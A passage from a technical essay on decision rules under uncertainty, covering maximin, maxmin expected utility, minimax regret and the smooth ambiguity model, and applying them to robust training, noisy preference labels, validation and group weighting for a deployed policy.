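Wald was more interested in cases where the statistician doesn't know the prior. His minimax rule treats the problem as a game in which Nature picks the true distribution and the statistician picks the procedure that minimises the greatest expected loss. With rewards instead of losses, the rule becomes maximin and selects B, which earns at least 8, over A, which may earn only 7.2.

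Wald thought it perhaps reasonable to act as if Nature wished to maximize the loss, though he conceded that "we can hardly say" it does. He also showed that, under general conditions, a minimax procedure gives the lowest average loss under some prior, called the least favourable. In this example, the prior is least favourable whenever the probability of the shift, p, is 56% or more, because the developer can then expect no more than 8. A developer who follows maximin therefore makes the same choice as one who puts p above 56%.

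A less extreme rule allows for several probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn 1 holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn 2 holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random wins $100. Many people would rather bet on urn 1, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability fits these choices, because black and red would each need a chance below 50% in urn 2. The choices make sense if people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. If the share of black balls could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour in urn 2 has a worst-case expected prize of $30, compared with $50 for urn 1.

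Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that this rule follows from two changes to the usual conditions. They require independence only when the third option has the same value in every state, and they add uncertainty aversion, which means that someone indifferent between two options never objects to a mixture of them. Mixing bets on black and red in urn 2, for example, gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. With the remaining conditions, there must be a set C of probability distributions and a utility function u such that the person ranks each option f by

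$$\min_{P\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)].$$

This is maxmin expected utility, which Kuhn and colleagues describe as a theoretical foundation for DRO. If the developer thinks p lies between 5% and 30%, A's lowest expected reward is 8.46 and the rule selects A. If the range is 10% to 70%, A's lowest expected reward is 7.74 and the rule selects B. Maximin is the special case in which p can be anything from 0% to 100%.

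*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes comparisons that need such a rule from those that do not. A choice is objectively rational if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its minimum expected utility over the set is higher. If the range is 5% to 30%, A is better at every value, so a pessimist and an optimist who accept that range would both choose A. The minimum is needed to decide only when the range includes values on both sides of 56%.

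### Why the worst case can mislead

The theorem shows that people with certain preferences act as if they had a set, but two people with the same data may have different sets, so the theorem does not determine which one a developer should use. Bariletto and colleagues note that the size of the set reflects both how little someone knows and how much they dislike uncertainty. A large radius can therefore mean weak evidence or a cautious developer, and it is impossible to tell which from the radius alone.

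Kuhn and colleagues also cite psychological and neuroscientific evidence that people avoid unknown odds, and a study that found the same tendency in rhesus macaques. Developers have little reason to avoid unknown odds just because people and monkeys do.

A more serious objection is that maximin gives full weight to the least favourable case, however unlikely it is. With the range of 10% to 70%, it selects B because of the upper limit, even if the developer considers 15% by far the most plausible value. The payoff without the shift hardly matters. If A earned 900 without the shift and still earned 7.2 with it, maximin would select B. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that the principle leads to absurd decisions and that John Rawls should not have based a theory of justice on it.

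Savage (1972; first edition 1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives an example about a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. The maximin choice is to buy a new ladder, and no imperfect test of the old one can change this. When the old ladder is defective, anyone who relies on such a test will sometimes climb it, and so will do worse on average than someone who always buys a new one.

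The same thing can happen with A and B. Suppose a test predicts with 99% accuracy whether the shift will occur, and the developer deploys A if it predicts no shift and B otherwise. This plan earns 8.99 on average without the shift and 7.992 with it. Since 7.992 is less than 8, maximin selects B regardless of the test result, giving up 0.99 if there is no shift to gain 0.008 if there is. To avoid this, the developer has to use the test result to narrow the ambiguity set before looking for the worst case.

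Worst-case reasoning can also be a poor guide when the stakes are modest. Savage discusses an example by the statistician Herman Rubin that applies directly to flipped labels. Suppose a developer rechecks 10,000 comparisons to estimate the share that are wrong. The natural estimate is the share found in the check. The estimate with the smallest worst-case squared error pulls that figure slightly towards 50%. Its average squared error is 2% lower than the natural estimate's if the true share is 50%, but about five times as high if the true share is 5%.

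### Regret and its limits

Savage proposed minimising the largest regret, where regret is an option's shortfall from the best option available in the same state. The reward-model method described earlier uses the same measure. Without the shift, A's regret is 0 and B's is 1. With the shift, A's regret is 0.8 and B's is 0. The largest regret is 0.8 for A and 1 for B, so minimax regret selects A, whereas maximin selects B.

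A mixture of A and B has a lower maximum regret than either policy alone. If the developer sends each prompt to A with probability m and to B otherwise, the regret is 1 − m without the shift and 0.8m with it. These are equal at m = 1/1.8, or about 56%, where the regret is 0.44. The mixture's reward is then 8.56 without the shift and 7.56 with it, so its guaranteed reward is lower than B's.

The test also works well under the regret rule. Following it has a regret of 0.01 without the shift and 0.008 with it, so the developer gives up almost nothing in either case. Savage thought the rule was most reasonable in situations like this, where an easy observation makes the largest regret small compared with what other serious options might lose. Without the test, the mixture's regret of 0.44 is about half of what either policy alone could lose, so the argument for the mixture is much weaker.

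Like maximin, minimax regret ignores probabilities. Savage imagines being offered an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, he would flip a coin to decide whether to accept, although in 1954 nearly everyone would have thought it a bad bet.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the result. Suppose the developer must deploy a single policy, and a new policy D earns 7 without the shift and 9 with it. With the shift, the best available reward is now 9, so A's regret rises to 1.8. B's largest regret is still 1, and D's is 2. Adding D therefore makes the developer switch from A to B. Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff and accepts that it rules out minimax regret as a definition of the best choice, but still defends it as a rule of thumb. Savage had less faith in the rule by the second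 edition, whose new preface lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

Regret can still help a group reach a compromise. In another of Savage's interpretations, the possible states are the opinions of different people, such as the members of a jury. Suppose one engineer puts the probability of the shift at 10% and another puts it at 80%. B has a regret of 0.82 by the first engineer's estimate, and A has a regret of 0.44 by the second's. Minimax regret selects A because its largest regret is smaller than B's. Maxmin expected utility selects B given the same two opinions.

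### A middle position

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep every plausible distribution but give each one a weight. A person with belief μ over the distributions ranks option f by

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\Big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\big)\Big].$$

If φ is linear, the model is equivalent to expected utility. If φ is concave, a drop in expected value counts for more than an equal gain, so the person prefers options whose expected values vary less between distributions. The spread of μ describes what the person doesn't know and the curvature of φ describes how much they mind not knowing it, whereas a radius combines the two.

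A convenient choice is $\varphi(v)=-e^{-v/\beta}$. Bariletto and colleagues report that it is equivalent to letting an adversary change μ at a price of β per unit of KL divergence. For policy A, the resulting value is

$$-\beta\log\big[(1-p)\,e^{-9/\beta}+p\,e^{-7.2/\beta}\big].$$

This has the same form as the effective reward in the section on reward models, but the average is now over possible futures. Setting the value equal to 8 gives the probability at which the developer should switch to B:

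$$p=\frac{e^{1/\beta}-1}{e^{1.8/\beta}-1}.$$

| β | Probability of the shift above which B is better |
|---|---|
| Very large | 56% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 4% |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0% |

The two ends of the table are expected value and maximin. A developer can also use the table to check whether a value of β is sensible. Anyone who chooses β = 0.25 should be willing to give up a reward of 1 in 96% of cases to avoid losing 0.8 in the other 4%.

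In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) give a new foundation for the smooth model and study the case where a person believes that enough data would reveal the true distribution. Corrupted data often do not fit this case, because more records reveal only $P_{\text{train}}$.

Bariletto and colleagues turned the smooth model into a training method. They draw random distributions from the learner's belief, which centres on the data and a prior guess, and compute the loss under each. They minimise the average of a function that rises increasingly steeply with the loss. Batches that the model fits badly therefore have a larger effect on its parameters. In simulated regressions with 100 records and 90 features, five of which mattered, the method predicted new data better than ordinary least squares, and its results varied less between samples.

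The researchers then replaced 5% of the records with draws from a very different distribution. The training loss fell and levelled off normally, but predictions on new data became less stable and eventually worse than those of ordinary least squares. A milder form of pessimism therefore did not protect the model from a small number of outliers. Dropping the worst-fitting records at each step, as DORO does, made the method better than least squares again, and the improvement held over 200 repetitions. The test used a linear model and obvious errors, so trimming may work less well on flipped preference labels, which are often plausible.

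### Choosing the radius

The theory behind the trimmed method treats the two kinds of error differently. As the sample grows, β grows and the pessimism fades, but the trimming share stays fixed and must be at least the true contamination rate. A developer who uses one radius for both kinds of error cannot treat them differently.

The radius can shrink to zero as data accumulate, Kuhn and colleagues explain, if the reference distribution at the centre of the set approaches the true one. For a chi-squared set, the earlier radius of 3.84/n adds 1.96 standard errors to the average loss. With 10,000 records, the radius is 0.00038. Now suppose that a fraction ε of the records are false. Removing them and scaling up the rest changes the distribution by a chi-squared divergence of

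$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

whatever the number of records. At ε = 5% this is 0.053, about 137 times the radius for sampling error. Beyond 73 records, a set that allows only for sampling error is too small to contain the clean data.

Enlarging the set to a radius of 0.053 would include the clean data but would not remove the false records from training. At that radius, the worst case adds 69% to the weight of a record whose loss is three standard deviations above average, and many such records may be false. Trimming or a corrected loss is usually a better way to handle contamination, with the radius kept for sampling error and later shifts.

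To set a radius for later shifts, the developer has to judge how the mix of prompts might change. The developer can begin with the groups of prompts that might become more common, measure each policy's reward on each group, and find the mix at which the choice of policy changes. A and B are equal when A fails on 20% of prompts, so the developer has to judge whether that share could plausibly rise above 20%. This is easier than judging whether 0.05 is a reasonable chi-squared radius. If the range of plausible mixes is narrow, an ambiguity set that allows only those mixes will be less pessimistic than a general set large enough to contain them.

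### Validation and known flip rates

Developers often choose such settings by validation: they train with several values and keep the one that does best on data held back from training. If the held-back data come from the same contaminated source, this rewards a model for reproducing the errors. With random flips at a known rate ε, the damage is limited. A model that agrees with the true labels a share a of the time will agree with the recorded labels

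$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

of the time. At ε = 20%, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 74% and 68%. The order is still correct, but the gap is smaller, so the developer needs more data to detect it. Solving the formula for a recovers the true accuracy.

When label flips are systematic, validation can choose the wrong model. The hurried annotators described earlier flipped 60% of the labels when the better response was shorter, which was the case in a fifth of comparisons. Suppose one model identifies the better response 90% of the time, whether it is longer or shorter, while another does so 90% of the time when it is longer but only 10% of the time when it is shorter.

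| Model | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate at both lengths | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Biased towards longer responses | 74.0% | 83.6% |

Validation on the recorded labels selects the biased model, and more labels from the same annotators would not change that.

A small set of trusted labels can prevent this. If careful annotators recheck 500 randomly chosen comparisons, they should find about 60 flipped labels, all among the roughly 100 comparisons in which the better response is shorter. The standard error on the overall 12% rate would be about 1.5 percentage points. Grouping the errors by length would show that a correction for random flips is unsuitable, and the unbiased model would score 16 points higher on the trusted labels.

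Trusted data also have limits. Five hundred comparisons may include only a few on a rare topic. A developer who tries many settings on them may also pick one that did well by luck, so it helps to keep some trusted labels for a final check. Clean labels from current prompts can guide the trimming share or the correction for flips, but they provide little information about future prompts. Setting the radius for distribution shift therefore requires data from the new conditions or a forecast of them.

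### People who exploit a policy's weaknesses

Some users are opponents, even though Wald doubted that Nature was one. If users can search for prompts on which a deployed policy fails, the probability of the shift depends on which policy the developer chooses. Deploying A could make the attack almost certain, while the same attack on B would achieve nothing. Expected value then also favours B, because the realistic comparison is 7.2 for A against 8 for B.

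This argument holds only if attackers supply enough of the prompts. A still earns more than B when their share is below one ninth, the same threshold as for the forward set. The ambiguity set must also reflect what attackers can do. For instance, a set that lets them change the rewards of harmless prompts may make the policy cautious in the wrong places. If the developer can collect examples of successful attacks, adding them to the training data may fix the failures with fewer drawbacks than guarding against every distribution in a set. Deliberate poisoning of the training data is a separate threat because the attacker acts before the learner does, and it calls for trimming or better control over data sources.

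### Severe or irreversible losses

A severe loss is a reason to change the reward before changing the decision rule. If each of A's failures earns −10 instead of 0, A's average reward without the shift falls from 9 to 8, the same as B's. Any chance of the shift then makes B better in expectation. A developer who can quantify the harm and roughly estimate the probability of the shift does not need maximin.

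Worst-case training is easier to justify when the harm is severe and its probability is so uncertain that plausible estimates lead to different choices. Even then, the worst-case objective is an average over prompts, so good results on easy prompts can offset disastrous ones on others. If A earned 12 on the prompts it handles well, its average reward under the shift would be 8.64, and DRO would select A over B even though A would fail on 28% of prompts.

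A constraint avoids this trade. Wald noted that statisticians may want to cap the probability of one type of error when it can cause deaths and the others cost only money. A developer could require, for example, that a policy fail on no more than 15% of prompts under every mix in the ambiguity set. This rules out A, however high its reward is elsewhere, and the developer can then choose the policy with the best average among those that remain. This approach works only if the developer can reliably recognise severe failures and at least one useful policy satisfies the constraint.

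Waiting for better evidence is also more valuable when a decision is hard to reverse. But a developer who assumes a fixed worst case can end up ignoring the test that would justify going ahead, as in the ladder example.

### Groups that the average neglects

The prompts on which A earns nothing may all come from one group of users. If that group makes up 10% of users and its share is stable, there is no uncertainty about the distribution, and the choice between A and B is a question of fairness. A developer can openly give the group more weight. If the group's weight is w, A earns 10(1 − w), so B is better once w exceeds 20%. A minimum reward for every group would also favour B, and users could see what the developer had promised.

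Group DRO is useful when the developer wants to protect several groups without deciding their weights in advance. The losses must be comparable between groups, since otherwise a group with harder tasks can keep the highest weight even after its results stop improving. Each group's data must also be fairly clean. If annotators have mislabelled a minority dialect, its high loss reflects their mistakes, and extra weight would make the policy fit those mistakes more closely. Trimming is also risky here because it may remove the dialect's correct records along with the mislabelled ones.

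A policy sometimes does badly on a group because it was trained on too few examples from that group or cannot distinguish the group's prompts from others. More data or better inputs could then improve that group's results without making other groups' results worse. Worst-case weights are worth using when the policy has enough good data but improving one group's results would still make another's worse.

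### Responses with little data

Poor coverage justifies pessimism because optimisation tends to pick options whose estimated value is too high. Suppose one treatment worked in 3 of 4 logged cases and another in 700 of 1,000. The first has the higher success rate, 75% against 70%, but a standard error of about 22 percentage points against 1.4. Subtracting one standard error gives 53% and 69%, so a cautious learner chooses the second. This is sensible if the learner cannot gather more evidence.

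If a trial is possible, 96 more cases would reduce the first treatment's standard error to about 4 points. The trial is paid for once, and the benefit of the better choice may last for years. Permanent pessimism is easier to defend when such trials are dangerous, slow or impossible. The penalty should also shrink as records accumulate, provided the records are accurate.
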